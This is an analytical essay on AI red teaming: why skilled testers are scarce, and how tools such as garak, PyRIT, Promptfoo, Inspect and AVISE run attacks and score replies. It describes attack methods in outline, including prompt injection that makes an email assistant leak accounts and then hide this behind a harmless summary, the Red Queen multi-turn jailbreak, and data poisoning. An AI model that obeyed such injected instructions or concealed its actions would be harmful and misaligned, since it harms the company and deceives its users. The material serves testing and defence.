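A thorough test of the company email assistant requires five kinds of knowledge. The team needs machine learning to understand how a language model processes text, and why an attack that fails once may work on the tenth try. It needs offensive security, the craft of breaking into systems, to find where an outsider could plant an instruction and how the stolen data could leave the company. It needs software engineering to build a mailbox of invented data, connect the assistant to it and record what happens, and statistics to plan the test and interpret its results. Finally, it needs people who understand the harm itself, such as an accountant who can say which leaked figures would hurt the company, or a lawyer who can grade the legal chatbot's answers.

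A beginner can still attack a chatbot. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had made or reused collections of prompts for red teaming. One interviewee who had made a collection was still in high school.

Judging the replies is harder. One interviewee pointed out that a jailbreak can be less harmful than it looks, since a model asked how to build a bomb may invent instructions that endanger nobody. Another said that machines cannot reliably judge instructions for making poison gas and that a professional has to do it. A third dropped 100 copyright prompts from the benchmark HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. A team without a chemist cannot tell a working recipe from a confident but useless one, so its attack success rate (ASR) may be a poor measure of danger.

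All 22 had a background in computer science. None had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery. Their training also affected what they looked for. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts and wanted to find many different attacks that worked. This idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The other two came from language processing and saw the task as detecting offensive or contradictory text. A lawyer or a network intruder would probably define success differently. Some of the disagreement over threat models may therefore come from testers defining success by the habits of their own discipline.

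### How rarely the skills overlap

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest figures on overlap. It reports an anonymous survey of 139 people working with machine learning. The survey asked about their knowledge of machine learning, security, and adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them).

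| Knowledge reported | Share of the 139 |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 82% |
| Security | 34.5% |
| Adversarial machine learning | 28.7% |
| Machine learning and security | 30.2% |
| All three | 17.3% |

Only a little over a third of those who knew machine learning also knew security. The true shares in industry were probably lower, because Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one devoted to a toolbox of attacks and defences. Nine people looked at the questionnaire but declined to answer because they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their field. Respondents reported their own knowledge, and nobody tested it. The figures also don't cover statistics, software engineering or knowledge of particular harms.

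In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, speaking at each one to the people who built the models and the people responsible for security. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The sample favoured organisations with mature machine-learning projects and good reasons to worry about security, such as banks, hospitals and security firms, so ordinary companies probably knew even less.

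Those interviews also show how knowledge of one field can mislead people in another. Many security analysts wrongly assumed that popular libraries for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, already resisted adversarial attacks. The assumption was natural, because an ordinary software library from Google or Facebook would normally have gone through security testing.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises three later studies that found much the same among people who build models. In 2021 Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because they put a working product first. (Kakkad and colleagues report 72 participants in that study, while Grosse and colleagues report 83.) In 2022 Bieringer and colleagues reported that practitioners often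 could not distinguish ordinary security from attacks on models. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people in 2023 and named lack of exposure to the subject and its tools as a key barrier. Their title quotes someone who calls himself "a stats guy" and says that security is not his field.

All of this evidence is old by the standards of AI, and some of what people lacked then now exists. For example, Kumar and colleagues asked for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning modelled on ATT&CK, and ATLAS now fills that role. But the people who test language models are still new to the work. Six of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees had done it for about two years, seven for one year, and many of the rest for only a few months.

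### What students and professionals learn

Many security students practise in capture-the-flag contests, where players solve a puzzle, usually by breaking into something, to reveal a hidden piece of text called the flag. Kakkad and colleagues tested whether such contests could teach attacks on machine learning. They recruited 15 students at Carnegie Mellon, including ten who specialised in information security and two in AI. All but one had used a contest platform before. Nine had learned about attacking websites that way and nine about cryptography, but only one about adversarial machine learning.

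Each student then had 15 minutes for each of two new challenges. In the easier one, the student typed sentences into a small model until it could sort six test sentences with at least 80% confidence. Twelve students solved this challenge, which shows how a model learns from its users but involves no attack. No student solved the harder one, which was to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would misinterpret orders for one kind of cookie.

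This result suggests that skill at ordinary hacking does not quickly carry over to attacking models. It does not prove this, because Kakkad and colleagues designed the second challenge to be advanced and had no comparison group of machine-learning students. Almost half of the participants also said 15 minutes was too short. Afterwards, more participants agreed that machine learning and security are connected, but the study did not measure what they learned.

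To represent industry in the comparison, Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for the university's alumni. Seven kept up with threats to machine learning, mostly through social media, and nobody mentioned contests. Their main statistical claim is that people with a security background worry more about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning makes no difference. If that were true, it would be a good argument for teaching security to engineers.

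The paper's own counts are the opposite of what this claim predicts. One of the seven professionals with some education in security called security extremely relevant to machine learning, compared with three of the five without any. The reported p-value of 0.035 was also miscalculated. It is only the probability of getting exactly this set of answers by chance, whereas Fisher's exact test, the method named in the paper, also adds the probabilities of all other sets that are no more likely. The sum is about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 12 people, even a correct calculation could have shown very little, and Kakkad and colleagues accept that nobody should generalise from a sample of this size.

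### Whether companies want the skill

Students may have had little reason to learn a skill that few employers asked for. In 2020 all 28 organisations in Kumar's interviews said the security of their AI systems mattered, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst, busy with malware and targeted phishing emails, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools.

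That attitude may have been reasonable. The practitioners in Grosse's survey reported real cases of poisoning and adversarial examples, but they worried more about ordinary threats such as stolen access and hijacked computers. When they dismissed an attack as irrelevant, it was often because their application made the attack infeasible. For example, a factory that trains a model only on readings from its own machines has little reason to hire an expert in poisoned web pages. Grosse and colleagues also found that organisations put more defences in place if they had already met threats or expected to become a target, which is consistent with demand following attacks.

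People without the skill may not notice attacks, which weakens this explanation. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect an attack on a machine-learning system or respond to one. In Grosse's survey, people who knew adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks, perhaps because they understood the danger better or because they chose the subject when it already worried them. Either way, a low count of attacks is weak evidence that a company doesn't need testers.

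Regulation has since created some demand for red teaming, but not always for skilled red teaming. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees took up the work to check models against the EU's AI Act. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One of them, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Another tester, at a social media company, was responsible for a quarter of such a list and had no wider goal to discuss with colleagues. Work like this needs patience more than knowledge of machine learning. An engineer at an online shop said the company did not want to be the worst in its industry at AI safety but was content to be second worst, since regulators would then leave it alone.

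Universities have their own incentives, and a researcher can publish a new attack without learning how to test a product in use. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees, who came from machine learning, disliked rewriting prompts because it seemed a small technical contribution. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees studied only single prompts and replies, although those who had studied longer conversations said that a harmful aim can be hidden across several turns.

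### Who is responsible inside a company

Even a company that wants its systems tested may not have decided who should do it, and can easily end up with no one responsible. One organisation in Kumar's interviews rented its machine learning from a cloud provider and expected the provider to make it robust. Ten of the 28 organisations interviewed worked with such services.

Even when a company assigns someone to red-team its software, the work can start late. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four mentioned cases where it began just before release. Any serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and a delay. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that by the fifth day the boss was hinting that the defenders should win, because it would save trouble later.

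In another case, testers found they could get into a weather-prediction system through a back door and pause its sensors. They also used the system to invent reports of weather disasters, which the managers at first liked as material for social media. Once the managers understood what the tests implied, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's design. The testers had the skill to find a serious weakness, but the organisation would rather not have known about it.

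The people who do this work are often junior. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and their average age was 26. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some people attacked and defended the same system. One interviewee thought that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model become less creative, because that knowledge steers where they look for faults.

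The work is also hard to stay in. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological help to staff who had to look at violent or pornographic output. At one company, men who found the pornography upsetting left or moved to other tasks, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. More training will not keep a team skilled if its experienced people leave.

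Automated tools had not made up for the lack of experienced staff. Eleven of the 15 interviewees, not counting two pilot interviews, had high hopes for automated red teaming but did not rely on the available tools, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

Ren and colleagues found their interviewees, five of whom were university researchers, through social networks and personal referrals. People recruited this way tend to know one another, and those with a grievance may have been keener to talk. All the interviewees worked in China, where the rules on banned content shape much of the testing, so the study cannot show how common these problems are at companies elsewhere. It does give some support to the Carnegie Mellon reviewers' doubts about the independence of internal teams.

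### Access to models

People outside the large developers face a different obstacle, which is keeping and paying for access to models. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees worked in a university lab that lost access to OpenAI's models because OpenAI had flagged it for breaking the terms of use. The lab's research required it to generate harmful content. Other interviewees mentioned the cost of sending many queries to a commercial model.

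Governments are gaining more access to AI models. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft said that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by such institutions and the agencies they work with. That may be true, but people learn to test advanced models by testing them, so if only a few institutions can, few people elsewhere will acquire the skill.

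Lack of access matters most for research on the newest commercial models. It cannot be the main reason for the overall shortage of testers, because anyone can download an open model and practise on it, and the company with the email assistant already controls its own mailbox.

Restricted access also distorts the surveys. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, 16 of whom worked in industry, and only three of those 16 agreed to talk. Fifteen of the 22 who took part were doctoral students. The researchers also left out work on security exploits when choosing whom to invite, so their sample cannot show how many people with that background now test language models. Some of the most skilled red teamers probably work inside the large developers and appear in none of these studies.

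### Weighing the explanations

Almost every study finds a lack of training, but training would not have helped the team that paused the weather sensors. For companies that already have a red team, the bigger obstacle seems to be that nobody with authority wants its results early enough to use them. The evidence for this comes from a small group in one country, although the incentives involved, such as the cost of a late change, exist everywhere.

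Weak demand explains the shortage of testers in 2020 better than it explains the shortage in 2026. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues could name only one company with an AI red team, Facebook. The largest developers' safety frameworks and the EU's AI Act now call for such testing. Smaller companies that only install an AI product may still see no reason to pay for a specialist, but none of the recent studies asked a broad sample of them.

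These studies mostly recorded what people said about their own knowledge and employers, and did not collect figures on vacancies, salaries or course places. They can therefore show that the shortage has several causes, but not how large it is or whether it is shrinking. To separate the effects of scarce training and weak demand, researchers would need to know whether employers struggle to fill red-teaming jobs or trained people struggle to find them.

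### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

One response is to bring in the missing knowledge from outside. In July 2026 Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Kumar, who wrote the announcement, led the 2020 interviews and now works on Microsoft's AI red team. The concern in 2020 was that most organisations knew little about attacks on machine learning. Kumar now argues that no single internal team, including Microsoft's, has all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to find the most dangerous failures.

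The interviews with dataset makers give some support to this. One interviewee asked a model in two languages whether long use of a mobile phone would affect his eyesight. The English answer was a harsh warning that it would ruin his vision, while the Chinese answer was not to worry and to carry on. A team that tested only in English would have missed the difference.

Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, without conditions on what they study, and is building a network of specialists who can take part in its own tests. Some of the labs are from outside the usual disciplines. Emily Tseng's Sociotechnical Safety Lab, for example, is in a department of human-centred design at the University of Washington, and received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026). An NYU group that studies the longer-term risks of language models received the same amount (NYU, 2026).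 If all 18 gifts are that size, they total $450,000. Each would support a small project but not a new research team.

A gift without conditions protects a lab's independence but does not by itself give it access to an unreleased model. The network of specialists could do more about the shortage, since its members would work on real tests alongside people who know machine learning and security, and they will need that contact. An engineer on a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that the company had consulted psychologists who did not understand how generative AI works. The questionnaires the psychologists normally use left many users confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot asked the questions.

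Software may supply some of the missing viewpoints more cheaply. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that rewrites attacks in the voice of an invented person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The 11 practitioners who tried it explored attacks they would not have thought of. But Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an invented person only approximates a real one, and an invented chemist cannot confirm that a recipe works.

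## What inspection of the tools shows

Most of the red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed did not rely on automated tools. Some of their reasons are easy to check, because a tool's code and documentation show who maintains it, which attacks it sends and what it records. Measuring how often its verdicts are right takes an experiment. By late 2026 the leading open tools had frequent releases and detailed logs, but users usually had to find out for themselves how far to trust the verdicts.

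### Metasploit and Kali Linux as a yardstick

Sinha and colleagues measure AI tools against Metasploit and Kali Linux, two free and widely used conventional security tools. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made attacks on known software flaws. A tester picks one and runs it against a computer with a few standard commands. Kali Linux is a version of the Linux operating system that comes with hundreds of security tools. Criminals use both, but Sinha and colleagues argue that defenders gain more, because they can find and repair flaws before release. Such tools also find the easy weaknesses, which real intruders try first, and this leaves specialists more time for the difficult ones.

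Five qualities make these products useful, and the same five are a fair test of an AI tool. The first is maintenance, since a tool soon becomes useless if nobody adds new attacks. The second is breadth. A team can scan a network, break into a server and crack its passwords without leaving Kali. The third is interoperability, which lets one tool use another's results. The fourth is logging, so the team can say exactly what it did. The fifth is reproducible findings. An attack that works on one version of a program will usually work on that version again, so the client's engineers can repeat it and check their fix.

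### From classifiers to language models

The older AI red-teaming tools attack models that sort inputs into categories. IBM released one of the best known, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), in 2018. A tester loads a model, picks an attack from the library, sets an explicit limit on the attacker, such as the ε in the first section, and compares the model's accuracy before and after the attack. Scoring is simple because the tester already knows the right answer, for example that a picture shows a stop sign. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) notes that ART handles audio, video, text and tables, but is hard to learn and depends on researchers to add the attacks they publish.

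Microsoft followed in 2021 with Counterfit, which automated attacks on models of any kind, wherever they ran. In 2024, Microsoft explained why Counterfit did not meet its needs for generative AI. Its red team now had to look for offensive or false content as well as security flaws. Repeating an attack on ordinary software usually gives the same result, but a generative system can answer the same prompt differently. Generative systems also varied much more, from standalone chatbots to features inside existing products, and from text to images and sound.

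Microsoft's replacement for Counterfit, the Python Risk Identification Tool (PyRIT), began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts and became public in February 2024. Its main benefit was speed. In a test of one of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, the team took hours instead of weeks to choose a category of harm, generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the replies. Microsoft still saw value in Counterfit for traditional machine learning, so PyRIT replaced it only for generative systems.

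The newer tools do little for a bank that wants to test a fraud detector, or a hospital with a model that reads X-rays. Some can send images and audio, but only to language models that accept them. Anyone testing a classifier still has to use ART, Counterfit or code from research papers. Lempinen and colleagues add that methods are scarce for newer kinds of model, such as those that keep learning after release. Judged by breadth, AI has two sets of tools with little overlap, and most of the recent work has gone into the set for language models.

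### How garak runs a test

The four tools below all follow the basic loop of attack, target, scorer and report, but they leave different parts of it to the tester. The most ready-made is garak, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to Metasploit and describes a run in these steps:

1. A generator connects garak to the target, which can be a bare model or a complete application.
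2. A probe supplies prompts that aim at one kind of failure. There are more than 190 probes, and garak runs all the active ones unless the tester chooses.
3. A buff may change the prompts first, for example by translating or encoding them.
4. The target answers each prompt several times, five by default, and a detector checks every answer for the failure in question.
5. An evaluator calculates the failure rate. garak then saves a full record of the run and a separate list of the attacks that worked.

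The failure rate is the share of answers that fail, not the share of prompts that work. If a probe has 168 prompts and the target gives 840 answers, five per prompt, then 42 failures make a rate of 5%. Those failures could come from 42 different prompts, which is 25% of them, or from as few as 9, which is about 5%. An attacker who can try again cares about the share of prompts that work at least once, and the tester has to calculate that from the log.

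CSET treats garak as a typical benchmark-style tool, with a fixed set of prompts and a threat model centred on prompt injection. NVIDIA's current description is broader and includes invented facts, leaked training data and malicious code, as well as probes that adapt to the target's answers. Each probe now probably has its own small threat model, because it comes with its own definition of success. This is convenient, but a team that runs the full scan has to decide which of the many threats in the results matter to it.

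### How PyRIT, Promptfoo and Inspect run a test

PyRIT leaves more to the tester, who starts by writing an objective and some prompts. Converters can disguise the prompts, for instance by translating them. PyRIT sends them to the target, and a scorer judges the reply. A single-turn attack ends there. In a multi-turn attack, another language model reads the reply and its score and writes the next message, until the attack succeeds or runs out of turns. PyRIT stores every exchange. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists three ways to use the tool: a command-line scanner, a browser interface for testing by hand, and a Python library for building custom attacks.

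PyRIT lets the tester choose the harm, but its design assumes the attacker is a persistent outsider who can talk to the system and adjust to its answers. It is less useful for testing against someone who poisons the training data or steals the model.

Promptfoo tests the application a company is about to release. According to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*, developers describe the prompts, expected outputs and criteria in configuration files, and Promptfoo runs the tests on demand or automatically whenever the code changes. For red teaming, a plugin generates test cases for one type of risk, and a strategy determines how to deliver them, such as over a long conversation. A grader then checks each reply against a set of rules.

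The plugins show that Promptfoo is made for companies. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) list tests for telecoms and financial firms, for medical advice about unapproved uses of drugs, and for collecting children's data without parental consent. Companies can also write a policy in ordinary language and have Promptfoo generate tests from it. The main asset to protect is therefore the company and its legal position, and an attack succeeds if it makes the AI system break the company's rules. This approach suits the legal chatbot better than most security tools do, because the chatbot can break a rule against false legal advice without being attacked.

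Since September 2025 Promptfoo has also given each system a risk score from 0 to 10, based on severity, probability and impact. A manager can track the score over time and block a release if it gets too high. But the score is much less useful for comparing companies than for tracking one, because companies can set the severity of their own policies and so could get different scores for identical behaviour.

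*Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute, leaves almost every choice to the user. It divides an evaluation into a dataset, solvers and a scorer. Each entry in the dataset pairs an input with the right answer or with guidance for grading. The solvers produce the output. The simplest sends the input to the model, and others hold a conversation or run an agent with tools. The scorer compares the final output with the answer or the guidance. The introductory example includes a question about where a character who has moved a sweater to the pantry will look for it. That question isn't adversarial, and Inspect becomes a red-teaming tool only when somebody adds an attack. Inspect also comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations, each with its own assumptions.

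| Tool | What the tester must supply | Where the attacks come from | Built-in threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | A connection to the target | Over 190 probes | A different one for each probe, mostly someone who sends prompts |
| PyRIT | An objective, starting prompts and a scorer | The tester's prompts, converters and a second model | A persistent outsider who talks to the system |
| Promptfoo | A description of the application and its rules | Plugins and strategies | Anyone whose input makes the application break the company's rules |
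| Inspect | A dataset, solvers and a scorer, or a ready-made evaluation | The tester | None, except in the ready-made evaluations |

The table partly explains why testers of the same system can disagree. Four teams could each install a different one of these programs, accept its defaults and believe they had red-teamed the product, even though each had tested against a different adversary. The skills described in the previous section matter here because Inspect and the PyRIT library can represent almost any threat model, but only if somebody on the team can program. CSET points out that teams without a programmer have to use whatever threat model the tool's developers built in.

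### Who checks the scorer

CSET inspected 23 resources it had learned about from people in the red-teaming community. Eighteen could run tests on a target directly, and the other five only helped testers, for example by generating prompts. Over half of the 18 used AI models to score replies. None explicitly supported scoring by a person during a test, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the scores were.

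These counts come from a sample of tools that practitioners happened to mention, so the exact proportions mean little. The finding about human scoring also needs qualification, because a team can always export the log and mark the replies by hand. In January 2026 Promptfoo added a filter that shows only the results a person has rated, and it already let paying customers change the grading rules and re-grade an old test without running it again. Re-grading would let the company with the email assistant score one set of replies by OWASP's rule and then by its own.

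The lack of reliability figures matters more. CSET points out that a red team can judge human testers by their education, experience and reputation. These signs are imperfect, but an AI model has no real equivalent, since it can appear to know a subject and still do badly at a task in it. Without published error rates, a team can correct its attack success rate (ASR) only by labeling a sample of replies itself.

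AVISE, a framework for building automated tests that Lempinen and colleagues at the University of Oulu released in April 2026, is a useful exception. Its first test is a version of an attack called Red Queen, in which the attacker pretends to be worried about somebody else's plans. For example, the attacker poses as a teacher who suspects that some students are making a fake passport, asks for help to prevent it, and gradually steers the model towards explaining how they would do it. Lempinen and colleagues ran 25 of the original 560 conversations on nine open models, first with fixed messages and then with a small language model that adapted each message to the previous reply. Another copy of the small model scored the results, and Lempinen and colleagues then read all 450 themselves.

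| | Fixed messages | Adapted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 225 | 225 |
| Successes according to the scorer | 60 | 113 |
| Of these, confirmed by hand | 16 | 101 |
| Successes the scorer missed | 3 | 7 |
| Correct verdicts | 79% | 92% |

The paper's abstract gives the 92% figure, but with fixed messages, 44 of the 60 successes the scorer reported were false. The scorer's errors also badly understate how much the second model helped. When the messages were adapted, the scorer's count of successes nearly doubled, from 60 to 113, while the count by hand rose almost sixfold, from 19 to 108.

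The ranking of the targets changes too. With fixed messages, the scorer counted 13 successful attacks on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, more than on any other model. Only one of the 13 was real, and the scorer missed one other successful attack. Because the scorer made more mistakes on some models than on others, the wrong model looked the most vulnerable, as Chouldechova and colleagues had warned could happen.

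A larger scorer would probably do better, since this one had only 3 billion parameters. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the scorer checked for potentially harmful instructions, while the researchers judged whether the reply could realistically help somebody commit the act. They do not report how often two human readers agreed. They could publish these error rates only because they had read 450 conversations, a few days' work for a small team. Other tool makers could do the same for their default scorers.

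### Testing agents

Scoring is harder when the target can take actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, compared PyRIT's features with what testing agents requires. It found full support for sending prompts in bulk, holding adaptive conversations, scoring replies and logging. PyRIT could also test how a model responds to a false claim that it now has an administrator's role, or to attempts to change its goal gradually.

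PyRIT only partly supported testing for the misuse of tools and testing over long tasks. It could keep up a long conversation but had no built-in way to detect drift in an agent's behaviour. It could not track an agent's internal state, such as its stored memories and current permissions, or test several agents working together. The evaluation puts PyRIT's support at about 80% for testing agents through prompts and 40% for checking the whole system. These figures look like rough judgements, since the underlying comparison consists of ticks and short comments.

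The central problem is that PyRIT scores only what an agent writes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it will disable the firewall. PyRIT can record and score that sentence, but it cannot detect whether the agent then did anything to the firewall.

Such a test could misjudge the email assistant in both directions. The scorer would record a successful attack if the assistant said it had forwarded the accounts but never sent a message. It would record a failed attack if the assistant sent the accounts to the attacker and then gave the employee a harmless summary of the email. The second mistake is worse, because the company would release the assistant believing it was safe. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends recording the agent's actual tool calls separately and comparing them with what it said.

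Other tools can already do some of this. Inspect runs agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and lets testers set rules for approving each tool call. A tester could build a mailbox there and check which messages were sent from it, although this tests a copy of the assistant and not the one employees use. Promptfoo can read traces, which are step-by-step records of what an application did, if developers have set the application up to produce them. garak has at least one probe for agents. So the gap the Cloud Security Alliance found is a limitation of PyRIT and of tests that read only text, and a team with good engineers can work around it.

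PyRIT is also changing. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance complained that it connected easily only to OpenAI's models, Microsoft's Azure service and general web addresses. Microsoft's page for version 1.2.1 lists 14 providers and products, and PyRIT can now operate an application through a web browser. The page doesn't mention any way to observe an agent's tool calls.

AVISE is meant to cover AI systems of every kind, with or without access to their internals, but the published test so far covers only conversations with language models.

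### Research code or maintained products

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues described most of the open tools as research code that was often not regularly maintained and unable to handle large production systems. They also thought that the tools focused on the model and ignored the software around it. They acknowledged that companies were developing commercial products, but said it was unclear how many people used them.

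This is wrong about the maintenance of the leading tools, and it was already wrong about garak's at the time. piwheels' *garak*, a list of the tool's releases, shows no gap longer than four months between July 2023 and March 2025. ecosyste.ms, which collects data from software registries, lists 411 versions of Promptfoo between May 2023 and May 2026, or about one every three days. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* gives Inspect's version as 0.3.225 on 23 May 2026, and it had reached 0.3.271 on 26 September, a similar pace.

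The current versions of garak and PyRIT are 0.18.0 and 1.2.1. Their pages give no release dates, but both must be recent, because *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed 0.17.1 and 1.1.0 as the latest versions on 9 November. Its publisher, the comparison site Agent Security Index, has not tested the products.

Sinha and colleagues are more persuasive about the less famous tools. CSET found that many benchmark-style tools had no active developer, so nobody adds new attacks to them. The Agent Security Index lists ten open tools, and the code of one had not changed since December 2025 and that of another since February 2026. Both are among the ten best known, and researchers publish many smaller projects with a paper and then abandon them. A survey of the whole field will find a lot of abandoned code, but a company choosing a tool needs to know about the leaders, which are products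 with paid staff.

Interoperability is improving. garak labels its probes with categories from OWASP's list and from the Common Weakness Enumeration, and Promptfoo can export its findings in SARIF, a standard format that other security software can read. In January 2026 the data company Databricks released BlackIce, which the Cloud Security Alliance describes as inspired by Kali. It packages 14 AI security tools, including PyRIT, so that testers don't have to install each one and resolve conflicts between them. BlackIce is convenient in the same way as Kali, but much smaller. Kali's tools also cover networks, passwords and web servers, and PyRIT does not test for network intrusion or ways around a login, so a team testing the whole email system still needs both AI security tools and conventional ones.

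The AI tools do best on logging, since garak, PyRIT and Inspect all keep the prompts and replies. Reproducing a finding is harder. PyRIT can replay the attacker's messages from a stored conversation exactly, but the target may answer differently, as Microsoft pointed out when it retired Counterfit from this work. Replay therefore doesn't guarantee the exact reproduction that the Cloud Security Alliance says PyRIT allows. A reproducible finding about a language model is usually a rate, such as how often an attack succeeds, and a second tester needs the model's version and settings to check it.

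Frequent updates make this harder still. One version of PyRIT rewrote large parts of the package, according to Microsoft's *Releases*, though Microsoft promised to warn of such changes in future. In November 2025 Promptfoo added the current time to all its grading instructions, and a month later it changed how severely it grades one type of attack. These changes are probably improvements, but a company whose score improved between October and December can't be sure that its product improved. Metasploit also changes often, but a new version doesn't change whether an intruder got in. When an AI tool includes its own scorer, an update can change the result as well as the attack, so a report should give the tool's version along with the score.

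Adoption is hard to measure. OpenAI says that over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, use Promptfoo's tools, but that could include both companies where one engineer tried them and companies that run them before every release. Socket's *promptfoo* page showed about 228,000 downloads a week in the spring of 2026, while pepy.tech counted almost 3.7 million downloads of Inspect over 30 days, or more than 800,000 a week. But on GitHub, where developers share code, about 27,000 people had marked Promptfoo as a favourite by November and only about 3,200 had marked Inspect. Some of the downloads are automatic, because a company that tests every change to its code may download the tool each time. Inspect leads in downloads and Promptfoo in favourites, so neither measure is a good guide to how many people use the tools, although both clearly have users well beyond the labs that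 wrote them.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Large companies have started to buy the makers of these tools. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo and build its tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and running AI agents. Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million from investors, according to Techzine. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the purchase price. In June OpenAI began to wind down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo instead.

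The Agent Security Index lists three other deals. The security company Zscaler announced in November 2025 that it had bought SPLX, and Anaconda, which distributes data science software, announced in August 2026 that it had bought Enkrypt AI. The security company CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Dreadnode. The buyers evidently expect demand for red-teaming tools. The deals are evidence of a growing market, but they are little evidence that the tools find the right flaws, because none of the buyers has to publish an error rate to sell the product.

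OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a question about independence, because OpenAI makes models that Promptfoo tests. OpenAI's customers can now buy an agent, the platform that runs it, the test it must pass and the records to show a regulator that it passed, all from one company. By contrast, Rapid7, which owns Metasploit, and OffSec, which maintains Kali, mostly test other people's software. Promptfoo's position is less unusual among the AI tools, since Microsoft and NVIDIA, which are behind two of the others, also develop language models. Inspect, a government project, is the only one of the four without a model developer behind it.

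The arrangement has advantages. Promptfoo expects more resources and access to research inside OpenAI, and it has promised to maintain the open-source version and keep supporting many providers. A developer also has good reason to want its customers' agents to be secure. Promptfoo's code remains under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute it. If OpenAI neglected the project or biased it in its own favour, others could continue from an earlier copy.

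The licence is a weaker protection than it seems, because a red-teaming tool's value depends largely on new attacks and good grading. OpenAI now decides which attacks the team works on first and how the standard graders judge a reply. Small choices could unintentionally favour OpenAI, for instance if the team tuned a grader mainly on refusals from OpenAI's models. The AVISE results show how much a scorer's errors can vary between models. Outsiders can read the grading instructions, but they would need hand-labelled replies from several companies' models to detect such a bias.

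CSET advises teams to ask whether a tool will expose sensitive information to an outside service. A list of the attacks that work on a product is highly sensitive, and a company that builds on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals may not want OpenAI to have it. Running the open-source version on the company's own computers, with a grader from a developer other than OpenAI, would reduce that risk.

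Who owns the tool hardly matters to a company that only wants to find the flaws in its email assistant, because a successful attack is easy to verify and worth fixing whoever found it. Ownership matters more when someone uses the results to choose between models or to satisfy a regulator. The buyer or regulator should then have the saved replies scored again by a scorer the developer does not control, which is easy to do from the logs.

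## Controlled experiments on scanners, scorers and instructions

A regulator can run a small controlled experiment by rescoring saved replies with a different scorer. The attacks, the target and the replies stay the same, so any change in the attack success rate (ASR) comes from the scorer. Researchers have run larger experiments of this kind on scorers, and similar ones on the written instructions that testers receive. They found that model scorers agree with people very well on some tests and no better than chance on others, depending largely on what the scorer has to decide.

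### Four scanners on four models

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four open tools in the second half of 2024. They chose garak, PyRIT, Giskard (from a company of the same name) and CyberSecEval, Meta's tool for testing models that write code. They sent about 5,000 prompts to four models. For jailbreaks, the tools reported these attack success rates:

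| Scanner | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Command R appeared to be the easiest of the four models to jailbreak when tested with garak, but among the hardest when tested with PyRIT. Each scanner used its own attacks and scorer, so these figures can't separate strong attacks from generous scoring.

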